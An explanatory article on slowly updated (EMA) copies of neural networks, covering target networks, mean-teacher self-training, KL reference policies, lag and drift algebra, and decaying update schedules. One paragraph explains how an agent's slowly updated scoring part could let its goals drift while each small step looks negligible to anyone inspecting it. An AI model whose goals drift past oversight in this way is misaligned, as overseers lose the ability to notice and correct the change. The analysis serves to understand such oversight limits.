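# Why a slowly updated copy of a network ends up following it, and what a fixed anchor adds

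## What is a slowly updated copy of a network, and why is one kept?

A slowly updated copy of a neural network is a second set of the network's parameters that training never adjusts directly. After each training step changes the first set, the second set moves a small fraction of the way towards it, so the copy changes later and more smoothly. Engineers have kept such copies for about a decade in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in image recognition where labelled pictures are scarce, and more recently in training language models. The copy supplies targets or serves as a point of comparison, and people keep it mostly because they expect it to be steadier than the network it copies.

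### The update rule

A network's parameters are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine its output for any input. Training changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, measures the error in the network's outputs, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each parameter that would increase the error. It then moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction. Each batch is only a random sample of the data, so the gradient is noisy and the parameters jitter even when their general direction is right. The network updated this way at every step is the live network, and θ stands for its parameters.

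The slow copy has the same structure and its own parameters, s, which usually start out equal to θ. After each training step the program applies one further rule:

s ← (1 − τ)s + τθ

The update rate τ is a small number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the gap between the two networks that the copy closes in one step. If a parameter is 2 in the copy and 3 in the live network, and τ = 0.001, its new value in the copy is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 3 = 2.001. If the live parameter stays at 3, the next update adds slightly less, because the gap has shrunk to 0.999. The copy's value reaches 2.5 after 693 steps and 2.999 after about 6,900.

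Applying this rule repeatedly makes the copy an exponential moving average (EMA) of the live network's past parameters. Every past value of θ has some weight in the average, and that weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − τ at each step. Its half-life is the number of steps n for which (1 − τ)ⁿ = 1/2, which gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − τ), or about 0.69/τ when τ is small. For τ = 0.001, the half-life is about 693 steps. After ten half-lives, an old value has less than a thousandth of its original weight.

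Papers often report 1 − τ instead, as β, η or m, so a "decay of 0.999" is an update rate of 0.001. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) used that rate for simulated robots. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a method for similar tasks, used τ = 0.005, a half-life of 138 steps. In *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), Tarvainen and Valpola lowered the rate from 0.01 (a half-life of 69 steps) at the start of training to 0.001 afterwards. They reasoned that the live network improves quickly at first, so the copy should forget the old, inaccurate parameters quickly, and that a longer memory helps once progress slows.

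### What the copy is for

Many reinforcement learning programs train a value network, which takes a situation and a possible action and estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards discounted. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the program calculates a target from the reward it has just received and the network's own estimate for the next situation. If a game-playing program scores 1 point, the network rates the next position at 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for the earlier position is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network had rated that earlier position at 8, training pushes the estimate up towards 10. But the two positions probably look alike, so the same update may also raise the next position's rating to 10.5, which moves the target to 10.45. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes a network in this position as "chasing its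 own tail", and its estimates can grow without limit.

This dependence of the target on the parameters being trained is called bootstrapping. The remedy is to have a second network, the target network, rate the next position. Lillicrap and colleagues used a slowly updated copy of the network being trained. When they removed the target network, learning was very poor in many of their test environments. They acknowledged that the copy may slow learning by delaying the spread of new value estimates, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this.

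In self-training, the copy serves as a teacher when labels are scarce. A collection may hold a few hundred pictures of house numbers labelled with the correct digit and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. A model can use the unlabelled pictures by creating pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as correct. In *Masked Unsupervised Self-training for Label-free Image Classification* (2022), the slow copy takes a lightly altered version of an unlabelled picture and assigns a probability to each class. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, the program uses that class as the label to train the live network (the student); otherwise it discards the prediction. For example, if the teacher gives a picture a 97% probability of showing a 7 and that exceeds the threshold, the program trains the student with 7 as the correct label.

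Tarvainen and Valpola's version, Mean Teacher, uses no threshold and trains the student to match all the teacher's probabilities, while both receive noisy versions of the same picture. On a house-number dataset with only 250 labels, training on the labels alone gave an error rate of 27.8%. Using the model as its own teacher reduced this to 9.7%, and using the slow copy as teacher reduced it to 4.4%. That is a large gain from a rule that takes one line of code, which explains much of the method's popularity. However, when the teacher is wrong, the student learns the mistake.

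The newest use is as a reference policy for a language model. A policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well, and without a constraint the model can end up producing worthless text that scores well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and fluent mathematics with badly wrong answers among the symptoms. The common precaution is to reduce the reward by a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

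The penalty needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference is zero when they assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Swapping the two models gives about 0.22, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners call it one. The penalty is largest where the trained model assigns high probability to something the reference assigns low probability.

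Most reference policies are frozen copies of the model from which training started, not slowly updated ones. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replaced the frozen reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model being trained, by analogy with the target network. Zhang and Ba call this an "EMA anchor", which is an awkward name because an anchor ordinarily stays in place. The word is better kept for a reference that training does not change, such as a saved checkpoint or a fixed dataset, and that pulls on the system or limits it.

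### Three things it is not

A target network need not change at every step. In DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, the copy stays fixed for a number of steps and the program then replaces it in full with the current live network. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) contrasts these "hard" updates with the "soft" updates of the EMA rule. Language model training can also use hard updates. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which concerns unusually long training runs, the KL penalty came to dominate the training objective as the model moved away from its reference, and updates shrank. The remedy was to reset the reference from time to time to a recent snapshot of the model. Hard updates change the copy all at once, while an EMA changes it gradually. Both kinds of copy are computed entirely from the live network's weights, and over a long run neither is tied to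 the starting point.

The second confusion is over the name "Polyak averaging", which reinforcement learning researchers often use for the EMA rule. Polyak–Ruppert averaging is an older and different idea. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, traces it to independent work by Boris Polyak and David Ruppert on noisy optimization. It takes the plain average of all the parameter values that training has passed through, to give a less noisy final answer. The same update rule can produce this average, as *Analysis of Schedule-Free Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) points out, provided the rate falls as 1/(t+1) with the step number t. After 10,000 steps, the plain average gives the first value of θ the same weight as the latest, while an EMA with τ = 0.001 gives the first value about 22,000 times less weight than the latest.

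A frozen checkpoint is a set of parameters saved at some moment and never changed. It corresponds to one end of the scale for τ. *Soft Actor-Critic* describes τ = 1 as copying the live network outright at every step and τ = 0 as never updating the copy. Over a fixed, short run, a very small τ is nearly as good as zero. But if the run continues indefinitely, the weight of the starting parameters in the copy shrinks towards zero for any positive τ, while it stays at 1 for τ = 0.

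### The hope and the claim

Slow copies are kept in the hope that they make training more stable. Lillicrap and colleagues say that the rule constrains the target values to change slowly, which makes learning much more stable. This is plainly right for the noise of single training steps. An erratic jump in the live network reaches the copy scaled down by τ, and if the next steps undo the jump, the copy hardly changes.

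Whether the copy stays near where it began, the other sense of "stable", is a separate question. The lag is the distance between the live network and the copy at a given moment. The drift rate is how far the copy moves in one step, and the total drift is how far it has moved from its starting point. An unanchored copy is one whose only input after the start is the live network. The claim to be examined is that a small τ limits such a copy's drift rate but not its total drift. The copy becomes a smoothed and delayed version of the live network, so if the live network moves away from its starting point and stays away, the copy does too.

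*LoopRPT* (2026), a training method for language models that run their layers in a loop, comes with a proof that its EMA teacher is a "slowly moving reference", in the sense that τ scales down each of its steps. The accompanying analysis also describes the teacher as a filtered version of the student that lags behind it. These properties are compatible, and although only the first sounds like a safeguard, the second matters over a typical training run. Tarvainen and Valpola plot 100,000 steps of training, which is 144 half-lives at τ = 0.001. By the end, the teacher's initial parameters contribute less than one part in 10⁴³ to its current ones. A full proof that the teacher follows the student would also have to account for how the student changes during training, particularly when it is itself learning from the teacher.

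People who use this method generally want the copy to follow the network rather than stay near its starting point. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compares three teachers for a language model acquiring new skills. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, since it could not reflect what the student had learned. Using the student as its own teacher was unstable, and an EMA of the student did best. *It Takes Two* (2026), on training language models to respect the privacy norms of a context, reports a similar finding about the update rate τ. At τ = 0.0001 the teacher lagged too far behind the student and the model did worse, while 0.01 could improve the final scores but made training less stable. The paper uses 0.001.

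An agent may also have components that are meant to stay fixed. Suppose one part predicts outcomes and another scores them, and the scores determine what the agent tries to bring about. The predicting part has to keep learning. The scoring part should not change how it scores outcomes merely because the rest of the agent has changed, but it cannot be left alone if the internal descriptions it scores keep shifting. Updating it slowly is a compromise, and it appeals to alignment researchers because each change is tiny and easy to inspect. But if a slowly updated copy ends up following the live network, this only delays the change in the agent's goals. Someone who compared the scoring part with its version from an hour earlier could find almost no difference each time, even as the agent's goals moved as far as the live network took them.

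## Where does the copy end up, and how far behind does it stay?

A few lines of algebra answer both questions if the training of the live network makes no use of the copy. The live network then takes the same path whether or not anyone keeps a copy, and the copy is just a calculation on that path. Some engineers do work this way. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers and kept several averages of each one on the side, with different update rates, none of which influenced the training. (When the live network also learns from the copy, the copy helps to determine the path, and that case needs its own analysis.)

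### The rule written out in full

Call the copy's starting parameters s₀ and the live network's parameters after step i θᵢ. After one step the copy is (1 − τ)s₀ + τθ₁. Applying the rule again gives (1 − τ)²s₀ + τ(1 − τ)θ₁ + τθ₂. Every further step multiplies what is already there by 1 − τ and adds the newest live value with weight τ, so after n steps

sₙ = (1 − τ)ⁿ s₀ + τ Σ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n.

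The weights are never negative and they add up to 1. Three things follow.

The starting parameters' share of the copy, (1 − τ)ⁿ after n steps, shrinks toward zero. With τ = 0.001, it is about 0.00005 after 10,000 steps and about two billionths after 20,000. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (Li and Gu, 2025) proves that in linear regression, the error from a bad starting point likewise shrinks exponentially with the number of steps under an EMA, but only polynomially under a plain average taken from the beginning. Over a long run, an EMA with constant τ therefore keeps less of its starting point than a plain average does.

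Each step moves the copy by τ times the gap, since sₙ − sₙ₋₁ = τ(θₙ − sₙ₋₁). *LoopRPT* uses this equation to show that its teacher moves slowly. The teacher sets the number of loops by adding up exit probabilities until the total passes a threshold. *LoopRPT* concludes that if the total clears the threshold with some margin, a sufficiently small update leaves the number of loops unchanged. This is correct from one teacher to the next, but a thousand small updates in the same direction can use up the margin.

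The copy is also a weighted average of its own start, s₀, and the live network's past values. If the live network has never been further than R from s₀, neither has the copy, so the copy can drift without limit only if the live network does. Conversely, if the live network drifts without limit, the copy must too. Solving the update rule for the live network gives θₙ = [sₙ − (1 − τ)sₙ₋₁]/τ, so if the copy has stayed within R of s₀, the live network cannot have gone further than (2 − τ)R/τ from s₀. For τ = 0.001 that limit is 1,999R, which the live network can reach only by jumping from one side of the copy to the other.

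### Four ways for the live network to move

One parameter is enough to show how far behind the copy stays. In each case below, τ is 0.001 and both networks start at zero.

If the live parameter jumps to 1 in a single step and stays there, the copy covers 1 − (1 − τ)ⁿ of the distance in n steps. That is half the distance after one half-life and, for τ = 0.001, 90% after 2,302 steps and 99% after 4,603.

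Real networks seldom jump once and then stand still, but they often settle gradually, and the copy still ends up in the same place as the live network. *Dual Student* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the live network's parameters converge to any limit, their EMA converges to the same limit. The proof relies on a step after which the live network stays very close to its limit. As training continues, the total weight on everything before that step, including the copy's starting value, shrinks to zero. This leaves an average of later values that are all very close to the limit.

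Ke and colleagues also measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. They compared a student and its EMA teacher with a pair of independent networks. The distance between student and teacher approached zero in both weights and predictions, while the independent networks stayed well apart. The student was learning from its teacher, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging. In Morales-Brotons and colleagues' work, the live network did not learn from the average, but the average still came to match it as the learning rate, which scales the size of the training steps, fell towards zero.

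**Steady motion.** If the live parameter increases by v at every step, the lag L first grows by v, and then the copy closes a fraction τ of it, so L becomes (1 − τ)(L + v). The lag levels off at v(1 − τ)/τ, which is 9.99 for v = 0.01 and τ = 0.001. After 100,000 steps the live parameter is at 1,000 and the copy is at about 990. After a million steps they are at 10,000 and about 9,990.

Updating the copy more slowly does not help much. With τ = 0.0001 the lag settles at 99.99, and after 100,000 steps the copy is at about 900. Making the updates ten times slower adds at most 90 units to the lag, however long the run.

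A small update rate also limits the copy's speed only at first. If the copy closes a thousandth of the gap per step, the gap widens until a thousandth of it equals v, and from then on the copy moves at exactly the live network's speed. Patsenker, Li and Kluger (2023), in *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion*, describe the two sets of weights as particles joined by a spring whose natural length is zero. A weaker spring has to stretch further, but it eventually pulls the second particle along at full speed. *Tracking Moving Agents via Inexact Online Gradient Descent Algorithm* (2017) finds the same pattern for a more general kind of tracker. When the target moves at constant velocity, the influence of the initial error decays exponentially and the tracking error ends up within a fixed bound.

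This lag is a defect for people who want a good finished model. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, study fine-tuning language models on small batches, where noise makes the quality of the generated text swing from step to step. An EMA reduces the swings but improves more slowly than the live network because it still includes old parameters. They correct this by adding to the average a multiple of the difference between the live network's current and starting parameters, which moves the copy forward. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected average gave better results than either the live network or the ordinary EMA, and it improved faster than the EMA.

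**A random walk.** Suppose each step of the live parameter is random, independent of the others, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Here it helps to have the lag for an arbitrary path. If the two networks start together and Δᵢ is the live network's i-th step, then

θₙ − sₙ = Σ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ Δᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n.

So the lag is a weighted sum of the live network's steps, in which only the recent steps have much weight. (*LoopRPT* prints this formula without one factor of 1 − τ, which makes the lag 0.5% too large at the rate it uses.) If the steps are independent, their variances add, and the lag's standard deviation settles near σ/√(2τ), or about 22σ. The live network's standard deviation keeps growing. After 100,000 steps it is σ√100,000, or about 316σ, and the copy's is about 314σ.

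Economists have also studied this case. Milton Friedman's "adaptive expectations" forecast a quantity from an exponentially weighted average of its past values. In 1960 John Muth showed that this is the best possible forecast when the quantity is a random walk observed only through independent noise, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains.

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) compares such an average with the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity of this kind. The filter's steady-state equations imply that a constant τ of 0.001 is the right choice when the underlying level moves by about a thousandth of the size of the noise at each step. For a level that never moves, the best weight on a new observation falls towards zero. A constant positive τ therefore best suits a target that is expected to wander.

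Finally, suppose the live parameter oscillates with a period of 100 steps. The weights that the average gives to past values change by only about 10% over one period, so the upswings and downswings nearly cancel. The copy's swings are about 1.6% as large as the live parameter's. Of the four motions, this is the only one that the copy mostly does not follow, and the only one that leaves the live network where it started.

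### Why a lasting change gets through

Signal processing has a name for a device that treats these motions so differently. An EMA is a low-pass filter, meaning that it lets slow variation through and weakens fast variation. One can describe any path as a mixture of oscillations of different frequencies, and the filter acts on each of them separately. *EMA-Nesterov* (2026) applies such a filter to the direction of a network's updates instead of to its weights, but the formula is the same. At a frequency of ω radians per step, the size of the oscillation in the copy, divided by its size in the live network, is

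τ / √(1 − 2(1 − τ) cos ω + (1 − τ)²).

This ratio is the filter's gain. For τ = 0.001 it takes these values:

| Period of the oscillation | Gain |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.6% |
| 1,000 steps | 16% |
| 10,000 steps | 85% |
| 100,000 steps | 99.8% |
| No oscillation (a lasting change) | 100% |

At zero frequency the cosine is 1 and the square root equals τ, so the gain is 1 for every positive τ. Making τ ten times smaller reduces the gain for an oscillation with a period of 10,000 steps to 16%, but the last row of the table does not change. If the network moves somewhere and stays there, the lasting part of that change is at zero frequency, and no constant positive τ weakens it.

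A larger step size τ reduces the copy's lag but lets in more noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) studies a general version of the problem and bounds the accumulated squared error by a sum of three terms. The term for a wrong start is inversely proportional to the step size, the term for the target's movement is inversely proportional to the square of the step size, and the term for noise grows with the step size.

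One can see both ends of this trade in *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021), which tried values of τ from 0.5 down to 0.0001 for a teacher that finds objects in pictures. At 0.5 the teacher was erratic and less accurate. At 0.0001 it was the steadiest of all but improved too slowly, and 0.01 gave the best accuracy. (Part of the damage at 0.5 probably came through the student, which was learning from the teacher's noisy labels.)

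### What the argument assumes

If the live network moves and stays there, the copy eventually moves there too. This assumes that τ stays above zero, that the run is long compared with the half-life, and that only the update rule changes the copy.

A constant positive τ meets the first premise, but rates that shrink during training may not, because the total amount of updating may then be finite. Rounding can also make the premise fail by accident. Many programs store parameters in 16-bit formats to save memory, and one common format, bfloat16, can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of 1/128. If a parameter in the copy is 1 and its live counterpart has moved to 2, the rule with τ = 0.001 gives a new value of 1.001, which the computer rounds back to 1. The copy's parameter then stays at 1 for as long as the live one remains at 2. This makes the copy an unintended anchor of sorts,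 which storing it in 32-bit numbers prevents.

The second premise can fail because fine-tuning runs can be short. *PE-OPSD* (2026) trains an image generator for 500 steps with a slow copy as its teacher. At τ = 0.001 the half-life is longer than the whole run, and the starting parameters still make up 61% of the teacher at the end. At τ = 0.01 they make up 0.7%, and at τ = 0.1 almost nothing. Images were best with τ = 0.001, slightly worse with τ = 0.01, and much worse with τ = 0.1. A frozen teacher did about as well as the slowest copy early on but then levelled off at a lower score. So the best teacher in this comparison was mostly the original model with some of the student mixed in. It stayed near its start because the run was short. After 5,000 steps with the same τ, the starting parameters would have made up only 0.7% of it.

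How much of the starting network remains in the copy therefore depends on the number of updates divided by the half-life, and papers do not always give enough detail to calculate this ratio. *LoopRPT* uses τ = 0.005, a half-life of 138 updates, and makes three passes over about 4,200 problems with a batch size of 8 on eight processors. If 8 is the total batch size, there are about 1,590 updates, and the initial parameters have a weight of 0.04% in the final copy. If each processor handles its own batch of 8, there are only about 200 updates, and that weight is 37%. Some programs also update the copy less often than the live network. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated it once every 16 training steps, which makes the half-life 16 times as long in training steps if τ is unchanged.

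One of Li and Gu's results requires a condition of this kind, that the starting point has less weight than an average step. They call the condition mild in practice. With τ = 0.001, a run needs about 9,100 steps to satisfy it, which is easy when training from scratch but demanding for a short fine-tuning run. They also point out that a very slow average has low noise partly because it puts a large weight on its starting point, which has no noise. A copy may therefore look steady in a short test mainly because it has barely moved from its starting point.

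The third premise excludes anything that would add another term to the sum, such as a pull towards a saved checkpoint, a gradient applied directly to the copy, or a manual reset. The ordinary EMA rule has no such term for the trained parameters. But a network may also contain numbers that training does not adjust by gradient. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch, or a running record of these. *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) points out that the usual EMA teacher averages the trained parameters but leaves out normalization. Such a teacher has the weights that the formula predicts, but its output for an image also depends on the other images in the batch.

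Averaging these statistics can also cause problems. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and averaged the statistics along with the weights. The slowest copies failed badly, but they recovered full performance when the researchers recomputed the statistics from the data without changing the averaged weights.

### Averaging weights is not averaging behaviour

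The proofs above cover only the copy's parameters, but people usually care about what the network outputs. Averaging two networks' parameters does not necessarily average their outputs. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and computes b × a × x. It returns x when both parameters are 1 and also when both are −1. Averaging those two settings makes both parameters 0, so the network returns 0 for every input.

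The problem nearly goes away when the networks are close together. With both parameters at 1 the network returns x, and with both at 1.1 it returns 1.21x, so the average output is 1.105x. The network with averaged parameters, both 1.05, returns 1.1025x. The outputs of the two original networks differ by 0.21x, but averaging the parameters instead of the outputs changes the result by only 0.0025x.

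*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) gives the general reason why a network with averaged parameters produces nearly the average of the individual networks' outputs. Near the averaged parameters, a network's output is approximately linear in its parameters. The deviations from the average sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel, leaving a difference on the order of the squared distance between the networks. The paper covers equally weighted averages, and *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) extends the result to unequally weighted ones, such as an EMA.

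The 2018 paper also tested the approximation on a 164-layer image classifier, using a series of networks saved during one training run. The class probabilities from the network with averaged weights differed by 0.079 from the average of the saved networks' predictions, compared with a difference of 0.126 between one saved network and the next. The network with averaged weights and the averaged predictions gave the same label for 95.26% of the pictures, while consecutive saved networks agreed on at most 87.33%.

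Averaging networks' weights no longer approximates averaging their predictions when the weights are far apart. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tried both methods on separately trained networks. When the networks started from different initial parameters, averaging their predictions gave better results because the networks were more varied, but averaging their weights gave worse ones.

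A slow copy averages successive states of a single network, so how closely it matches the live network depends on how far that network moves in a few half-lives of the average. If the live network has stopped changing, the copy has the same weights and, normalization statistics aside, the same behaviour. If the live network's weights move in a straight line at constant speed, the copy has exactly the weights the live network had (1 − τ)/τ steps earlier, and it behaves like that earlier version. For τ = 0.001, the lag is 999 steps.

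When the live network follows a curved path, the copy can end up somewhere the live network has never been. If the live network goes round a circle once every 100 steps, the copy settles at a distance of only 1.6% of the radius from the centre. Something similar seems to happen in practice, and it seems to be useful. In the 2018 paper, training at a high learning rate moved around the edge of a region of good networks, and an average of the points it visited lay further inside and made fewer errors on new pictures. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also found that their averages were more accurate than the live network and less affected by wrong labels in the training data. Restarting the live network from the average didn't help, because noisy training steps quickly undid the improvement. They describe the average as simply a good point near the live network's latest parameters.

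## Can the update rate be chosen so that total drift is limited?

Total drift can be limited, but only if the update rate keeps falling during training, and falls fast enough that the copy almost stops learning. A lower constant rate only delays the drift. Dividing τ by ten makes the half-life ten times as long, so a run ten times as long cancels the benefit.

### How fast the rate must fall

Write τₜ for the update rate at step t. Each update multiplies the weight of everything already in the copy by 1 − τₜ, so after n steps the starting parameters have the weight

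Wₙ = (1 − τ₁)(1 − τ₂) … (1 − τₙ).

This product never increases, so it approaches a limit. If no rate equals 1, which would overwrite the copy completely, the limit is above zero exactly when the rates have a finite sum.

Suppose the sum τ₁ + τ₂ + … is infinite. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), Wₙ is at most exp(−(τ₁ + … + τₙ)). This bound goes to zero as n grows, so Wₙ does too.

Now suppose the sum of the rates is finite. Then from some step onwards, the remaining rates add up to less than ½. The product (1 − a)(1 − b) equals 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. The same reasoning works for any number of factors, so the product of the remaining factors is more than ½. The earlier factors are a finite number of positive numbers, so their product is positive too. The weight on the starting value therefore never falls below some positive number.

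To preserve much of the copy's starting values, the sum of the update rates must be small as well as finite. When the individual rates are small, the weight Wₙ left on the starting values is close to exp(−sum), so a sum of 1 leaves them about 37% of the weight and a sum of 10 leaves them about 0.005%.

For example, suppose the rate starts at 0.001 and is multiplied by 0.999 at every step. The rates add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1, and the copy's starting value permanently keeps about 37% of the weight. If the live parameter again rises by 0.01 per step, a copy with a constant rate of 0.001 reaches about 990 after 100,000 steps and keeps rising. With the shrinking rate, the copy settles near 8, however far the live parameter rises.

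The drawback is that the copy stops responding to the live network. Half of all the updating it will ever do happens in the first 693 steps, and 99% in the first 4,603. By step 10,000 the remaining rates add up to about 0.00005, so if the live network then moves to a new place and stays there, the copy will cover less than one part in 20,000 of the distance, even given unlimited time. The copy has in effect become an anchor, but one that nobody chose, since it is a mixture of the starting network and whatever the live network was doing while the rates were still high. It therefore keeps traces of mistakes the live network made around step 500 and picks up almost nothing the live network discovers at step 20,000.

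Even a finite sum does not hold the copy against every possible live network. Each step moves the copy by τₜ times the gap, so its total drift is at most the largest gap multiplied by the sum of the rates. If the gap grows as fast as the rates shrink, the copy can still travel any distance. In the example, the gap would have to double about every 693 steps, which anyone watching the run would notice. (A rate that falls when the copy strays too far from a saved checkpoint is a different device, since the checkpoint then acts as an anchor.)

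### The plain average

In a plain average of all past values, the update rate falls towards zero without a designed schedule, but so does the weight of the starting value. If the starting value counts as the first entry, the rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Once the average holds n values, the start's weight is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which equals 1/n. The sum of the rates is infinite, although it grows so slowly that it reaches only 13.4 after a million values. Squaring each rate, to give 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, makes the sum finite, and the start's weight then falls towards one half instead of zero.

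Suppose the live network always stays a distance r ahead of the copy. Each step then moves the copy by τₜr, so its total drift is r times the sum of the rates. At a constant rate of 1/1000, the copy drifts 5r in 5,000 steps. A plain average that already holds 1,000 values starts at almost the same rate, 1/1001, but needs about 147,000 steps to drift as far. This is because the rates from 1/1001 to 1/N add up to roughly ln(N/1000), which reaches 5 when N is about 148,000.

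| Steps taken | Drift at a constant 1/1000 | Drift of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5r | 1.8r |
| 147,000 | 147r | 5r |
| 1 million | 1,000r | 6.9r |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000r | 13.8r |

With the plain average, drift grows logarithmically. It has no upper limit, but drifting a second 5r would take nearly 22 million more steps, so an engineer might reasonably treat the copy as stationary.

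That reassuring result depends heavily on the assumption that the live network moves further only as the copy catches up. If the live network moves independently of the copy, the plain average drifts much further. A live parameter that rises by 0.01 per step reaches 1,000 after 100,000 steps, while the plain average of its path reaches 500 and stays at half the live value for the rest of the run. If the live parameter instead stays constant for 1,000 steps and then jumps to a new fixed value, the average covers half the jump in another 1,000 steps, 90% in 9,000 and 99% in 99,000. An EMA with τ = 0.001 covers 99% in only 4,603 steps, but both averages eventually approach the new value.

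### Why convergence proofs ask for an infinite sum

The same sum appears in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), where the step sizes are chosen to make it infinite. The paper considers an experimenter looking for the input level at which a noisy response has a given average, such as the dose to which half the subjects respond. After the n-th trial, the experimenter changes the level by aₙ times the difference between the desired response and the observed one.

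Robbins and Monro proved that the levels converge to the right one from any first guess, under certain conditions on the response and on the step sizes aₙ. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, which lets the noise average out. The step sizes must also satisfy a condition which implies that their sum is infinite. The sequence 1/n meets both requirements. The proof assumes that each response is bounded, so the level can never move further than a constant times the sum of the step sizes. If that sum were finite, the level could never reach the right one from a first guess that was too far away. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient Methods*, a set of optimization lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, calls the requirement of an infinite sum the "infinite travel condition".

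The slow copy's rule has the same form, since it changes s by τₜ(θₜ − s). With a constant τ, the rates and their squares both have infinite sums, so the copy never stops responding to noise. With the shrinking schedule whose rates total 1, the effect of noise dies away, but the copy keeps part of its starting value. The plain average meets both conditions, since its rates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite one.

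In the experimenter's problem, the starting point is an arbitrary guess, so a good procedure removes its influence. Someone who keeps a slow copy to preserve the original network wants that influence to last. No update schedule can do both. The copy can reach the live network's final state from any starting point only if the starting point's weight goes to zero, so a copy that retains some of that weight will generally stop short of the final state.

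### A copy of a copy

Another way to slow the response is to add a second copy that follows the first by the same rule and at the same rate. With the steadily moving parameter, the second copy eventually trails the first by as much as the first trails the live network, so it is at about 980 after 100,000 steps. When the live parameter jumps and stays put, the second copy takes about 1,680 steps to get halfway to the new value, compared with 693 for the first.

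The starting parameters last a little longer in the second copy. Their weight there is (1 − τ)ⁿ(1 + nτ), which after 10,000 steps at τ = 0.001 is about 0.0005, compared with 0.00005 in the first copy. The weight still goes to zero as n increases, because (1 − τ)ⁿ shrinks faster than 1 + nτ grows.

Longer chains behave the same way, because each copy passes on a lasting change in full. Ten copies in a row settle 99.9 behind the moving parameter, almost the same lag as a single copy with τ = 0.0001, but they use ten times the memory. Chains do remove noise well. A second copy shrinks an oscillation with a period of 100 steps from 1.6% of its original size to about 0.025%.

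In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used a chain of this kind to train an image model with 6.7 billion parameters. The model learns from a slow copy of itself, and late in training another network, the "Gram teacher", helps it recover local detail it has lost. The Gram teacher begins as an early snapshot of the slow copy. Every 10,000 steps, the slow copy's current state replaces it, up to three times.

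The Gram teacher's three replacements have update rates that add up to 3, but the finite-sum rule does not apply because it excludes rates of 1. Each replacement has a rate of 1, so it erases the previous snapshot entirely. After the last replacement, the Gram teacher stays fixed as a snapshot of the slow copy at that moment.

### Schedules in use

Many programs that learn from unlabelled data do lower the update rate to zero by the end of training. An influential example is BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, designed to learn from pictures without labels. The live network sees one altered version of a picture and learns to predict the slow copy's output for another. Over a run of K steps, the rate at step k is

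τₖ = 0.004 × (1 + cos(πk/K))/2,

which falls from 0.004 to zero along half a cosine wave.

The average rate is 0.002, so the rates over K steps add up to 0.002K. Grill and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures, in batches of 4,096. That makes about 312,000 steps, so the rates add up to about 625 and the starting parameters have a weight of roughly 10⁻²⁷¹ in the final copy. The falling rate instead preserves a late state of the copy. The rates in the last tenth of the run add up to about 1, so the copy as it stood nine-tenths of the way through still makes up a little over a third of the final one.

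BYOL starts from random parameters, so there was no reason to preserve its starting point. In shorter runs, Grill and colleagues also tried a target that kept its initial random parameters throughout training. A simple classifier trained on the resulting network's outputs identified 18.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 72.5% when the target was a slowly updated copy.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, adopted the same range and cosine shape for DINO, another method for learning from unlabelled pictures. Schedules like these are still common. *Re-JEPA* (2026), on tracking movement from the electrical activity of muscles, lowers the rate from 0.004 to zero in a straight line over 400 passes through the data. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), on brain recordings, lowers it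 from 0.001 to zero over 30,000 steps and then keeps the teacher frozen for roughly the last 2.6% of training. The rates in that schedule add up to 15, so when the freeze begins the starting parameters have a weight of about three ten-millionths in the teacher. From then on the teacher is a fixed anchor, but it ties the student to a network that has nearly finished training rather than to the starting one.

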